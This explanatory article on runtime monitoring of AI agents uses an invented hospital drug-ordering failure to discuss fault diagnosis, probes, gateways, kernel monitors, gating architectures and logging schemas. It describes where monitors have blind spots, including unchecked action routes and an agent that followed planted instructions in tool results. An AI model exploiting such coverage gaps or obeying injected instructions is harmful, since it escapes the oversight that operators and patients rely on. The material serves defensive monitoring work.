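# Runtime monitoring of deployed AI systems and the separation of diagnosis from the system monitored

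## What runtime monitoring is, and one case to follow

Runtime monitoring means observing a computer system while it does its real work, so that people or software can detect problems, find their causes and fix them. Operators have monitored servers and networks this way for decades, and they now monitor AI agents too. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions step by step and carries them out through tools, such as a database query or an ordering form. The monitored system includes the model, the prompts that instruct it, the tools, the memory that persists between steps, and the software that connects these parts.

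A monitor is a component that receives observations of the running system and gives a verdict on them. Many of the observations that are easiest to collect come from the monitored system itself, as log files and the model's account of what it did. This raises the question of whether the people or programs that explain a failure should rely on the model involved and the logs it wrote.

### The pharmacy case

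In this invented case, a hospital ward asks an AI agent to order a drug for a patient. The agent checks the patient's record and finds no obstacle. It then calls the ordering service, a program run by the hospital pharmacy, through connecting software that puts the model's request into the format the service requires. The pharmacy's developers have just renamed one field in that format, but the connecting software still sends the old name, so the service rejects the request and returns an error message. The connecting software discards this message, and the model receives a reply with no sign of trouble. The agent writes "status: ok" in its log, the same line it writes after a successful order, and tells the ward that the order has been placed, although no order exists.

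Nothing crashed and no alarm went off. The cause is quite ordinary. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) lists changed, incompatible and misused programming interfaces among the causes of failure in AI services, along with simple mismatches such as passing a number to a program that takes text.

### Events, traces and verdicts

Monitors process events, which are recorded occurrences with a time, a source and data. A trace is the ordered sequence of events belonging to one task or request. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, defines these terms formally for AI agents. An event is a tuple ⟨ι, a, k, t, d⟩ of an identifier, the source, the kind of event, a timestamp and the data. A monitor is a small state machine that moves to a new state with each observation, then returns either a verdict or nothing.

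A monitor for the rule that the agent must check the patient's record before ordering a drug needs three states: not yet checked, checked, and violated. A record check moves it from "not yet checked" to "checked", and an order that arrives before any check moves it to "violated". The field of runtime verification compares traces with formal rules in this way. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to rules of this form, such as the rule that an irreversible action on an object requires earlier approval for that object. In the pharmacy case, the monitor would find no violation, because the agent checked the record first and the rule concerns only the sequence of the steps.

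To catch the problem, a rule must distinguish an attempt from its effect. Ferrando treats the two as different observations, since a request that a service or gate rejects belongs in the history of what the agent tried but not in the history of what changed in the world. The pharmacy trace contains an attempt to order but no completed order, and the agent's log line does not clearly distinguish the two.

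### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions of failure, error and fault. A system's service is its behaviour as its users perceive it, and those users may be people or other programs. A failure occurs when the delivered service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Faults can lie dormant until an input activates them, and many errors never reach a user.

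The failure in the pharmacy case is the message to the ward, which reports an order that does not exist. The error is the incorrect state that led to the message, in which the model's working text and the log both record a success. Two faults combined to cause this error. The external fault arose when the pharmacy changed its interface and nobody updated the connecting software. The internal fault was code in the monitored system that discards error messages. That code had been there since release but did no harm while every call succeeded. Avižienis and colleagues call this kind of internal fault a vulnerability, because an external fault cannot damage the system without one.

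The same chain runs between the components. When one component fails, the component that relies on it receives an external fault. Here the connecting software failed first, by giving the model a reply that showed no error when a request had been rejected, and that reply led to the false message. An investigator who looks only at the message might conclude that the model made the order up and try to fix the problem by rewriting prompts.

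Failures also differ in how easy they are to notice. Yu and colleagues report 173 outages of ChatGPT in 2023, and users generally notice an outage. The ward, by contrast, received an answer that was fluent and timely but false. Avižienis and colleagues would call this a content failure, because the information was wrong, and an unsignalled failure, because no warning came with it.

### Detection, diagnosis and repair

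Detection establishes that something is wrong. Diagnosis establishes which fault caused the problem and in which part, and the component or team that does this is the diagnoser. Repair removes the damage or the cause. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell separate these steps in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, where detection produces a signal that an error is present and diagnosis identifies the cause's location and type. They also divide repair into error handling, which clears the incorrect state, and fault handling, which stops the fault from acting again, for instance by taking the faulty component out of service.

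Suppose a nurse calls the pharmacy at noon to ask where the drug is. The pharmacist looks for the order, finds none, and so detects the error. Entering the order by hand handles the error for this patient without any diagnosis, but the next order will fail in the same way. An automatic retry would not help either, because the service will reject an outdated field name every time. Retrying works for intermittent faults, such as a congested network. Choosing a lasting repair therefore requires knowing something about the type of fault, which is the practical reason for diagnosis.

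How far back a diagnosis should go depends partly on who will act on it. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* points out that any cause has causes of its own, and that calling one of them the fault is a way to stop tracing back at a point that suits the person asking. For the pharmacy's developers, the fault is the unannounced renaming, while for the agent's developers it is the code that discards errors. Both groups would be right, but if only one made its repair, the other fault would remain.

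### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers test agents before release, and better tests would have helped here. A test in which the ordering service returns an error would have exposed the code that discards errors, even while that fault was dormant. But no test on the day of release could have revealed that a field would later be renamed. Even now, a test suite that runs against an imitation of the ordering service would pass if the imitation accepts the old field name.

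Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) make the point more generally in *Beyond Component Testing*, a mapping study of 262 papers. Integration tests rely on stable interfaces, but the tools an agent calls keep changing during deployment, sometimes without notice. A claim that was true at release can therefore become false even though the system still passes every release test. Mirto and colleagues also note that the same starting state can lead an agent to different sequences of actions, so one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed. Goals such as "escalate appropriately" also depend too much on context to be specified completely. They still want to test interface contracts, deliberately inject faults into tool replies, and keep tool formats under version control.

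This evidence has limits. The study counts and classifies papers without grading their quality, its comparison of testing methods is the reviewers' own synthesis, and it describes evidence on whole runs of deployed agents as scarce. Only 14 of the 262 papers deal mainly with whether a safety claim stays valid over time. However, the pharmacy argument requires little empirical support, because it depends only on the fact that someone else controls the interface and can change it on any day.

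This difficulty also arises outside AI. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) expected that it would be "virtually impossible" to build test systems as large and complex as the real ones. They suggested running new components in the live system, beside trusted ones that do a similar job.

### The MAPE-K loop

Kephart and Chess worked at IBM, which was then promoting the automatic detection, diagnosis and repair of faults in computing systems and networks, known as autonomic fault management. Their design pairs each managed element, such as a database or server, with an autonomic manager, a program that observes and adjusts the element. The manager runs a loop called MAPE-K, after its four stages and the knowledge they share.

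```
              AUTONOMIC MANAGER
  +-----------------------------------+
  |     Analyse  ------->  Plan       |
  |        ^                 |        |
  |        |    Knowledge    v        |
  |     Monitor           Execute     |
  +--------^-----------------|--------+
           |                 |
        sensors          effectors
           |                 v
  +-----------------------------------+
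  |          MANAGED ELEMENT          |
  +-----------------------------------+
```

Telford (2004), in *The Autonomic Computing Architecture*, a set of IBM lecture slides, describes the parts roughly as follows.

- Monitor: collect details from the system and organise them into situations that need analysis.
- Analyse: examine those situations and decide whether something has to change.
- Plan: create or select a plan for making the change.
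- Execute: carry out the plan.
- Knowledge: hold what the stages have in common, such as policies and lists of known symptoms.

The manager reads the managed element through sensors and changes it through effectors. "Monitor" has a narrower meaning here than in runtime verification. The monitor stage only gathers and sorts data, while the analyse stage produces the verdict and any diagnosis.

A monitoring loop can go from detection to repair without diagnosis. In one of Telford's examples, a policy covers servers of a certain type. The manager receives an event recording that an application has stopped, looks up the state of a related service, finds that the policy's condition holds, and restarts the application without finding out why it stopped. That may be good enough for a crashed server program. In the pharmacy case, the loop would not start, because its trigger is an event that records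 a problem and the agent's log contains only "status: ok".

### Three kinds of separation

It is common advice to keep diagnosis independent of the monitored system, but "independent" can mean at least three things. The diagnoser may be something other than the model whose work it examines. It may run in a separate process, which is a running program with its own memory. Or it may use evidence other than the logs that the monitored system wrote. A design can have any of these properties without the others.

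Separating diagnosis from the model guards against the model repeating its own misjudgement when asked to review its work. If the ward asks the agent whether the order went through, the model consults a working text in which the order succeeded, and will probably confirm it. A second model, or a plain program, does not share the first model's tendencies, but it has the same information if it reads the same log.

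Running a monitor outside the agent's process protects it from crashes and interference. In a shared process, a crash can take down both, and hostile code may be able to alter the monitor. Ferrando's framework shows that where a monitor runs is a separate decision from the choice of model, since its monitors can be ordinary Python functions inside the agent's program or separate services reached over a network. Ferrando warns that restricting what a monitor receives does not isolate malicious code in the same process. A monitor on its own machine avoids these problems, but if the agent's log is its only source, it can still receive a false "status: ok".

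Separation from the logs is the property that matters most for the missing order, and Ferrando gives a condition that explains why. Write obs(τ) for what a monitor receives from a trace τ, and b(τ) for the answer it ought to give. A monitor that always answers correctly can exist if and only if, for every two traces τ and τ′ that may occur,

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

Let τ be a run in which the pharmacy accepted the order, and τ′ the run in which it rejected the order. A monitor that reads only the agent's log receives the same line in both cases, but the correct answers differ, so the condition fails. A more capable model couldn't distinguish the two runs from this log either. The result depends on what the log contains. If the agent had recorded the pharmacy's order number after each real order, the monitor could have noticed that the number was missing in τ′.

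The table applies the three properties to five possible designs.

| Design | Outside the model | Outside the process | Not reliant on the agent's logs | Can find the missing order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's model rereads its own log | No | No | No | No |
| A second model in the agent's process reads the log | Yes | No | No | No |
| A service on another machine reads the log | Yes | Yes | No | No |
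| The agent's model looks the order up in the pharmacy's records | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the lookup works |
| A service on another machine looks the order up in the pharmacy's records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fourth design requires few resources and would have worked well for the ward, but the lookup must not pass through the same connecting software. If it does, the code that discarded the first error may discard the next, and the agent and its check would both fail from one cause, which is a common-cause failure.

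IBM's early designs separated diagnosis from the monitored system in some of these ways but not others. Kephart and Chess describe an accounting system in which an upgrade installs five modules and tests then find faulty output in three. The system returns to its old version, and a component separate from the modules, the "problem determiner", works out which of the three caused the fault. It uses another component's periodic probes to identify which modules depend on which, and otherwise analyses log files. If the faulty module had logged its work as successful, the problem determiner would have had to detect the contradiction from the dependencies alone.

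Looking up the order also only detects the failure. The pharmacy's records show that the order is missing, but not whether the agent never sent it, the network lost it or the service refused it. Ganek and Corbi (2003), also writing about IBM's programme, described the same problem with a bank transaction that passes through a database and several web servers. Without an end-to-end view, it is hard to tell which component stopped the transaction. For the hospital, the useful evidence is the ordering service's own record of the rejected request, which includes the unrecognised field name. A diagnoser who can compare that record with the reply that reached the model will see that the connecting software lost the error message.

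## Where a monitor can observe an AI system

The ordering service recorded the rejected request, but the agent's log did not include it. What a monitor can find therefore depends on where it looks. A monitor can observe an AI agent in six main places, and the table lists what each would have contained on the morning of the failed drug order.

| Observation point | Source of the signal | Contents in the pharmacy case |
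|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | The users and the model | The ward's request and the false message |
| Internal activations | The model's computation | Numbers computed from a reply that showed no error |
| Reasoning text | The model | Probably a note that the order went through |
| Tool calls | The connecting software, or a gateway between it and the service | The model's request and, on the service's side, the error message |
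| Host and network activity | The operating system | A connection to the ordering service |
| Outcomes in the world | The ordering service and the people who use it | No order, and a record of the rejected request |

### What the model reads, computes and writes

Inputs and outputs are usually the easiest signal to collect, since they already pass through the operator's servers. A text monitor, often a second language model, reads the conversation and classifies it, for instance as harmful or harmless. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) tested several monitors on responses from a model with 32 billion parameters. The best text monitor had an AUROC of 0.996, meaning a 99.6% chance of scoring a random harmful response above a random safe one. On responses the model was still writing, it flagged 95% of the harmful ones and 6% of the safe ones.

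*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) warns that monitoring all traffic with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of the service. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, relays a warning that activity logs may hold personal data which firms cannot legally share without consent. It also notes that some employees take work questions to AI services on personal accounts, which the employer can't monitor.

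In the pharmacy case, a text monitor would have had little evidence that the message to the ward was false, because only a comparison with the pharmacy's records would have shown it.

Activations are the numbers that a model computes inside its layers as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. The model computes its activations anyway, so only the probe adds computation. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and estimated that they cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model monitor. They also tried a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. The cascade had a lower error rate than the language model alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. Google has since deployed probes of this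 kind in Gemini.

Guan and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.982, slightly below the text monitor, and another probe, almost as accurate, needed roughly 760,000 times less added computation. Only someone who can read the activations of the model producing the text gets this saving. Anyone else has to run the finished text through their own model, which takes about as much computation as running any other second model.

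It is tempting to think that activations reveal something the text cannot. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives a short argument against this. Let O be everything the model has received and written so far, A its activations, and Y the fact that a monitor tries to predict. The model computes A from O, so A = f(O), and therefore

I(Y; A | O) = 0.

Someone who already has O learns nothing more about Y from A. A probe can still be useful in practice, because it may extract with little compute what a text classifier of limited size would miss. But in the pharmacy case, the rejection never reached the model. If the connecting software passes on the same reply whether the order was rejected or placed, the activations are identical in both runs, and no probe can tell them apart.

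Gao also shows that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee useful alarms. In one test, an agent read tool results containing planted instructions, and a probe predicted whether the agent would follow them. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at an alarm threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. The test fell two cases short of the minimum Gao had set beforehand, so the result is better treated as a warning than as a measured detection rate.

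Monitoring an agent is difficult partly because a monitor can raise a false alarm at every step of the agent's task. If each safe step triggers one with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one false alarm in n safe steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5% and n = 10, this is about 40%.

Probes may also need repair after a model is updated. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small models and retested them after updating the models. Storing the model's weights at lower precision rarely damaged the probes, with scores falling by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. After fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, scores fell that far in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. In a follow-up test, Duan repaired all 111 damaged probes by realigning the activations, without newly labelled data. An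 operator who fine-tunes a model should therefore recheck its probes, but may not have to rebuild them.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This text can show a plan or a mistaken assumption while there is still time to intervene, and reading it takes about as much work as reading any other text. Rao and colleagues list poor access to model reasoning among the gaps in current monitoring, and describe work on monitoring that reasoning as promising but unfinished. However faithfully the text reflects the model's computation, it cannot include facts the model never received. It is also weak evidence of what people have done. Ferrando does not accept a model's statement that someone approved an action as evidence of the approval.

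### What the agent does

A tool call has a name and arguments in fixed fields, so ordinary code can check it without interpreting prose. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* sorts the rules for such checks into four classes. The first concerns only the current call, such as a ban on orders without a dose. The second relates the call to earlier data, such as a requirement that the patient in the order is the one whose record the agent read. The third sets time limits, such as a requirement that the agent checked the record within the past hour. The fourth concerns the meaning of free text, such as whether a note to the ward is misleading. Monitors that check only the structure of a trace cannot apply rules in this last class.

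Monitors that check each tool call separately are the simplest to build, but they miss many violations. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* that a single tool call rarely breaks a rule and that violations usually arise from a combination of several steps. To catch these, a monitor must store history and keep each task's history separate.

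A tool call can also look different depending on where it is recorded. A monitor between the model and the connecting software would have recorded a sensible order and a reply without an error. A gateway (a program that relays traffic between the agent and its tools) placed between the connecting software and the ordering service would have recorded the outdated field name and the rejection.

But a gateway covers only the traffic that passes through it. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026) identified 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and worked out which of them a monitor can check from each position. A gateway checks one to three routes unconditionally, depending on how the operator has arranged the network. Permission checks inside the agent's program cover five, and a monitor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could cover 13.

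Kernel monitoring covers a wide range of activity but in less detail. Its records include file names and network addresses, but not the content of messages, and they don't identify the tool or conversation behind an operation. They also include activity from unrelated programs. In the pharmacy case, they would show a connection to the ordering service, just as they would after a successful order. A kernel monitor must also run on the same machine as the agent, and it may work only with certain software versions. The product that Toyoda and colleagues tested loaded on only one of the kernel versions they tried.

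Toyoda and colleagues then replayed a fixed set of 15 actions through real products. A gateway combined with the agent's own permission checks covered all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions. The kernel product covered seven of those eight actions and no tool calls, because it only checks operations its developers have hooked. Together, the two would have checked 14 of the 15 actions. The replay tested only four of the 15 routes and involved no language model, so the wider coverage figures rest on analysis of the designs. Even so, they are a good reason to combine monitors at different levels.

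### Outcomes in the world

The most direct evidence is the change the agent was supposed to make, such as an order in the pharmacy's list or a drug on the ward. This evidence comes from the services and people the agent acts on, so a fault in the agent's logging does not alter it. But someone has to get access to it. The pharmacy may be a separate organisation with its own privacy duties, and Rao and colleagues note that AI developers, hosts and providers each hold only part of the information needed for monitoring. The evidence can also arrive late, since a missing drug may go unnoticed until a nurse looks for it.

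Services can make outcomes much easier to check. In the test environment of *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), the trace includes lost replies, retries, the final state of the service, and commit points, which are the moments when a service makes a change permanent. An investigator can use these records to tell an order that failed from one that succeeded but whose confirmation was lost. This matters for repair because repeating a successful order could send the patient a double supply.

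### Recording an operation or holding it

At some of these points a monitor can hold an operation before allowing or blocking it, which is called interposition. At other points it can only record what happens, which is called passive observation. Ferrando's proposed architecture, AgenticRV, supports both. It connects to an agent through adapters, each written for a particular framework or protocol. It has adapters for LangGraph, a framework for building agents as graphs of steps, for the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and for Agent2Agent, which connects agents to each other.

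Suppose the hospital uses AgenticRV to enforce the rule that the agent must check a patient's record before ordering a drug. An order would pass through these steps.

1. The adapter holds the call to the ordering tool and emits a canonical event. Canonical events have a common outer format, whichever adapter emits them, and carry whatever data the source provides.
2. A projection selects the fields that a particular monitor may receive. Here the monitor needs the tool's name and the patient's identity, but not the ward's notes.
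3. An abstraction converts those fields into the monitor's own input, such as "record checked: yes, order pending: yes".
4. The monitor returns a verdict, and AgenticRV normalises it by translating it into a shared vocabulary, for example permit, reject, inconclusive or error.
5. A decision policy combines the verdicts of all monitors and chooses a reaction that the adapter can carry out. Under one of the built-in policies, a single rejection is enough to block the call.
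6. The adapter releases or suppresses the order and emits another event that records what it did.

Very different kinds of monitors can be used together in this arrangement because the policy only handles normalised verdicts. An operator can also replace one monitor with another. Ferrando proves that the decisions stay the same if the new monitor gives the same normalised verdicts with the same priority and permissions, and times out in the same cases.

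Whether an adapter can hold an operation depends on where the adapter is. AgenticRV can hold tool calls, requests to tool servers and messages to other agents if developers have wrapped them in its code. It can observe, but not hold, the text a model produces, the completion of a step, and results and errors. An adapter in passive mode also reports requests before they go out, so an event that arrives before an operation doesn't prove that anyone can stop the operation.

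*PolicyGuide* (2026) uses interposition with a language model as the monitor. The runtime intercepts any tool call that would change something and that the current stage of the workflow does not authorise. The model then judges the entire history up to that point, and ordinary code checks its answer against a fixed list of tools. This design can apply rules written in prose, but each intercepted call requires another run of a language model.

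### When an observation is sufficient

Projection and abstraction both discard information, and can discard too much for the monitor to answer correctly. Ferrando's condition, that histories which look the same to the monitor must have the same correct answer, applies to what remains after both. If the condition holds, the monitor can be a lookup table that gives each possible observation the answer shared by all the histories that produce it. If the condition fails, some entry in the table would have to contain two different answers.

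In the pharmacy case, the question is whether the order exists when the agent is about to report to the ward. If the ordering service sends a receipt directly to the monitor for every order it accepts, three histories are possible.

| History | Agent's log | Receipt at the monitor | Order exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service accepts the order and the receipt arrives | "status: ok" | Yes | Yes |
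| The service rejects the order | "status: ok" | No | No |
| The service accepts the order and the receipt is lost | "status: ok" | No | Yes |

A monitor cannot distinguish these rows from the log alone. If it also sees the receipt, it can tell an accepted order from a rejected one, so the observation is sufficient as long as receipts always arrive.

If the network can lose a receipt, the last two rows look the same but have different answers, and the condition fails again. The hospital could restore the condition by looking up the order in the pharmacy's list. It could also ask the more cautious question of whether there is proof of the order. The answer is then no in both rows, so the monitor can correctly hold back the message to the ward, although this will sometimes delay a true one. Ferrando notes more generally that rejecting every ambiguous request keeps unsafe ones out but may also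 stop safe ones, and doesn't recover the missing information.

The useful operation to hold is the report to the ward, since there was nothing wrong with placing the order. AgenticRV cannot hold a model's ordinary text, so the developers would have to route that report through a guarded tool.

The receipt must also identify the patient and the request, or a receipt for someone else's order could pass as proof. Removing events that seem irrelevant can mislead the monitor too. Ferrando describes a rule that requires approval within the last six observations. If an engineer filters out routine diagnostic events to save time, fewer observations separate the approval from the action, so an approval that is too old can fall within the last six.

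### Attempts and completed effects

The distinction between an attempt and its effect matters once a monitor can block operations. Suppose the agent tries to order a drug before checking the patient's record, and the monitor blocks the order. If the agent then checks the record and tries again, the order should go through.

A simple monitor for the rule "the agent never attempts an order before a record check" would prevent this. The blocked attempt breaks the rule permanently, so the monitor stays in its "violated" state, and a policy that blocks on every violation will reject all later orders. Ferrando calls this fail-stop behaviour. It may suit a task that should end after any violation, but the monitor does not check whether the later orders are safe.

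A gate can instead judge each request against the effects that have already completed. Let u be the sequence of completed effects, x the effect now waiting, and L the set of safe sequences. The gate permits x only if the extended sequence ux belongs to L. A blocked attempt leaves u unchanged, so the agent can recover from it. Resetting the monitor after each rejection could erase earlier approvals, or a record that someone had withdrawn one. A separate audit monitor can keep the history of failed attempts for people to examine.

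### When blocking prevents harm

Ferrando proves by induction that such a gate keeps every sequence of completed effects safe under four assumptions, each of which can fail in practice. The empty sequence is safe, a blocked request adds nothing to a sequence, and the gate releases an effect only if the sequence would still be safe with that effect added.

1. Every effect passes through a gate. This fails if the agent has another route to the same effect, such as a tool that developers forgot to wrap. In the tests by Toyoda and colleagues, eight of the 15 actions took effect without any check, even with a gateway and permission checks both in place.
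2. Decisions and effects happen one at a time. If two copies of the agent order the same drug simultaneously, the gate may check each order against a history that does not yet include the other. Both then pass a rule that allows only one order.
3. A monitor whose verdict is mandatory rejects every unsafe request before its release. This fails if the monitor's rule is wrong, if its view lacks the necessary information, or if it never receives the event. A correct verdict that arrives after the release is also too late.
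4. A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, actually stops the operation. This fails if the adapter cannot block at that point, if the block itself malfunctions, or if the operator has chosen to let operations through when the monitor fails.

The last of these possibilities is often a deliberate choice. When a required verdict is missing, for example because the monitor has crashed or timed out, a fail-open system releases the operation and a fail-closed system blocks it. Ferrando's guarantee requires a fail-closed system, but a broken monitor can then stop the hospital's drug orders. A hospital might reasonably use fail-closed for opioids and fail-open for saline, and give staff a phone number to call when the gate blocks an order.

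Even if all four assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only effects that happen. The patient in the pharmacy case was at risk because an order was missing, and blocking cannot create one. Preventing that kind of harm requires a monitor that detects when an expected effect is missing, and a person or system that acts on the warning.

### Tests of AgenticRV

Ferrando tested the architecture on an agent that responds to computer incidents by gathering diagnostics, saving a checkpoint, applying a fix and sending a report outside the organisation. A temporal monitor, built with an existing tool, Reelay, allowed a fix only if approval had been given within the last six steps and a checkpoint saved within the last three. It also rejected reports that the application had classified as secret. A separate program checked each report's destination and searched its text for a particular secret string.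 A script supplied the agent's actions, so no language model took part.

In another experiment, approvals passed through LangGraph and reports through the Model Context Protocol. Each report required approval for the specific incident it described. Ferrando kept both monitors active but changed what the temporal monitor received.

| Experiment | Configuration | Unsafe requests executed | Safe requests blocked |
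|---|---|---|---|
| One workflow | No monitor | 6 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| One workflow | Temporal monitor only | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| One workflow | Report monitor only | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| One workflow | Both monitors | 0 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Two adapters | Full view for each incident | 0 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| Two adapters | Incident identity removed | 1 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| Two adapters | Reporting events only | 0 of 6 | 2 of 2 |

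The monitors made different mistakes because they received different information. The temporal monitor missed a report to an unapproved destination and a secret report that the application had wrongly marked as public. The report monitor missed the fixes with absent or outdated approvals. In the experiment with two adapters, removing the incident's identity let the approval for one incident justify a report on another. Removing the approval events made the monitor block every legitimate report because it had no evidence of approval.

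These small, constructed cases demonstrate the mechanism, but the perfect scores do not predict how well it would perform on real agents. Ferrando also ran a small language model once through each of four scenarios. The gate blocked the intended operations, but four runs cannot establish an error rate. Ferrando checked the temporal monitor more thoroughly, comparing it with an independently written program on all 1,554 sequences of up to four events drawn from six types. The two agreed on all 5,910 verdicts. Another 35 cases tested the limits of six and three steps.

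The added delay was small in absolute terms. On a laptop-class processor, a LangGraph workflow with a single step took 0.22 milliseconds by itself, 0.92 with AgenticRV attached, and 1.33 with one monitor. A guarded tool call took 0.30 milliseconds without a monitor, 0.57 with one and 1.17 with eight. Writing an audit record added less than 0.1 milliseconds. The monitored workflow took six times as long, but it did almost no work, and a call to a language model usually takes far longer than a millisecond. The monitors in these timings returned their verdicts immediately and ran in the same process as the agent. Ferrando did not time Reelay, monitors on other machines, or several tasks running at once, so the figures include the delay from connecting a monitor but omit most of the time needed for checking.

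## Standard formats for logged events

To find out why the drug order failed, a diagnoser has to compare records that different teams wrote. The order might appear as "task 83" in the agent's log, as "request 4417" in a gateway's log, and only by patient and time in the pharmacy's log. An event schema is an agreed set of fields and meanings for recording events. If all three teams use the same schema, one program can read all three logs.

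### What a schema fixes and what it leaves open

Field names and types are the easy part of a format to standardize. If every system records the time of an event in the same field and time zone, a program can sort the events from all of them by time. If the systems also share identifiers, the program can pick out the events that belong to one customer order.

Agreeing on what each field means takes more work. For example, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, from the open-source monitoring standards project OpenTelemetry, defines a field for the number of input tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. Some providers report a single total, while others separately report cached tokens, which they have stored from earlier requests. The conventions therefore specify that the number should include cached tokens, even if the recording software has to add up the parts. Without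 that rule, two systems could use the same field name for different quantities.

A schema leaves much of an event's payload open. OpenTelemetry's field for the arguments of a tool call has the type "any", because different tools take different arguments. A schema also doesn't ensure that a program records every event. Developers often run tools from their own code, which automatic recording software may not cover, so OpenTelemetry encourages them to record these calls themselves. If they forget, the log will be missing those calls but still conform to the schema.

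A schema also doesn't ensure that a record is true. The agent's "status: ok" could appear in a valid event even if it were false, because a validator would confirm only that the field exists and contains text. Under OpenTelemetry's definition, the provider's name reflects the recording software's "best knowledge" and may not be the name of the company that ran the model. Several providers accept requests in OpenAI's format, so software that sees only the format can name the wrong provider.

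### IBM's Common Base Event

IBM met this problem in the early 2000s, when it was developing autonomic managers for servers, databases and networks that all had their own log formats. Its solution was the Common Base Event, an XML format with three main parts:

- the reporter, which is the component that reports the event
- the source, which is the component that the event is about
- the situation, which describes what happened in a fixed vocabulary.

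The vocabulary has twelve categories, including start, stop, connect, request and dependency, and each has a few fixed values. A request situation, for instance, records whether a request has started or completed and whether it succeeded. A manager can therefore count failed requests across many products without interpreting their error messages. Those messages go into a free-text field, and extra fields hold any other data a product records.

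The WSDM Event Format has the same three parts. It belongs to Web Services Distributed Management, a 2005 standard from the standards organisation OASIS for managing computing resources over web services. The format also records the time of the report separately from the time of the situation, so a reader can see how late the report was.

Recording an event's reporter separately from its source helps investigators locate faults. Suppose a gateway reports that the ordering service rejected a request. A format with a single "component" field would have to omit one of the two, and an investigator might look for the fault in the gateway, which only reported it. Separate fields also make it easier to suspect a faulty reporter. If one gateway reports failures in ten services within a minute and no other component does, the fault is more likely to be in the gateway or its network connection than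 in all ten services. The Common Base Event requires a reporter field only when the reporter and the source differ, so an event without one is a component's report about itself.

However, a reporter that is separate from the agent may still depend on it for information. IBM also supplied an adapter that converted existing log files into Common Base Events. If such an adapter read the agent's log, the resulting event would have the adapter as its reporter, although all the information came from the agent. To judge whether a report is independent, a diagnoser must know how the reporter obtained its information, and neither format requires the reporter to state this.

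IBM later built the Common Event Infrastructure, a set of programming interfaces and services for creating, storing and distributing these events. Both formats seem to have largely fallen out of use. IBM's specification and best-practice guide survive as copies that the Internet Archive made in 2012 and 2013, and OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI use a different structure.

### OpenTelemetry's records of AI agents

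OpenTelemetry's basic record for following a task is the span. A span describes one timed operation and has a name, a start, an end and a set of attributes. It also contains its own identifier, the identifier of its parent span and a trace identifier that is the same for the whole task. From these, a program can reconstruct the task as a tree. For the pharmacy case, the tree would look roughly like this:

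```
invoke_agent ward-ordering        the whole task
├── chat                          the model decides to check the record
├── execute_tool read_record      the agent reads the patient's record
├── chat                          the model decides to order the drug
├── execute_tool place_order      the order that the pharmacy rejects
└── chat                          the model writes the false message
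```

The conventions for model and tool calls define two of these span types. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add the span for the agent's run. The table shows the spans' main attributes as of April 2026.

| Span | Main attributes | Recorded only if someone opts in |
|---|---|---|
| Model call (`chat`) | Provider, model requested, model that answered, token counts, reason the model stopped | Instructions, messages, output, list of available tools |
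| Agent run (`invoke_agent`) | Agent's name, identifier and version, conversation identifier | Instructions, messages, output, list of available tools |
| Tool call (`execute_tool`) | Tool's name and type, call identifier, class of error | Arguments, result |

Some of these attributes help diagnose errors that begin after an update. An operator may request a model by a general name and receive answers from a particular dated version. If the agent starts making mistakes on the day the provider changes that version, the fields for the requested and answering models will show the change. The field for the agent's version shows updates that the hospital makes itself.

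Few attributes are required, though. For a tool call, the conventions require only the type of operation and, if it ended in an error, the class of error. The tool's name is recommended but not required. A span can therefore meet every requirement and still contain very little information useful for diagnosis.

### Content that nobody records by default

OpenTelemetry's conventions recommend that recording software not capture instructions, messages or outputs by default, because this content is often sensitive and often large. Tool arguments and results are also opt-in, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information. This default makes sense in a hospital, where a full record of each conversation would copy patients' details into a system that many engineers can read.

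The default also removes much of the evidence. The span for the failed order would show that the agent called a tool named `place_order` and how long the call took, but not the drug, the dose, the patient or the tool's reply.

OpenTelemetry describes a compromise for production systems, in which the operator stores the content elsewhere, with separate access controls, and puts only a reference to it on the span. The hospital could then let engineers see all the spans but give only a few investigators access to the patients' data. As of April 2026, the conventions had no standard format for these references and listed this as work to be done, so two products that store content externally may be unable to follow each other's references.

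The field for a tool's result covers only successful calls. A failed call instead has an error class, such as "timeout", and the recording software can add a free-text description. There is no structured field for the rejection text, which the hospital would most like to see.

### Joining the two sides of a call

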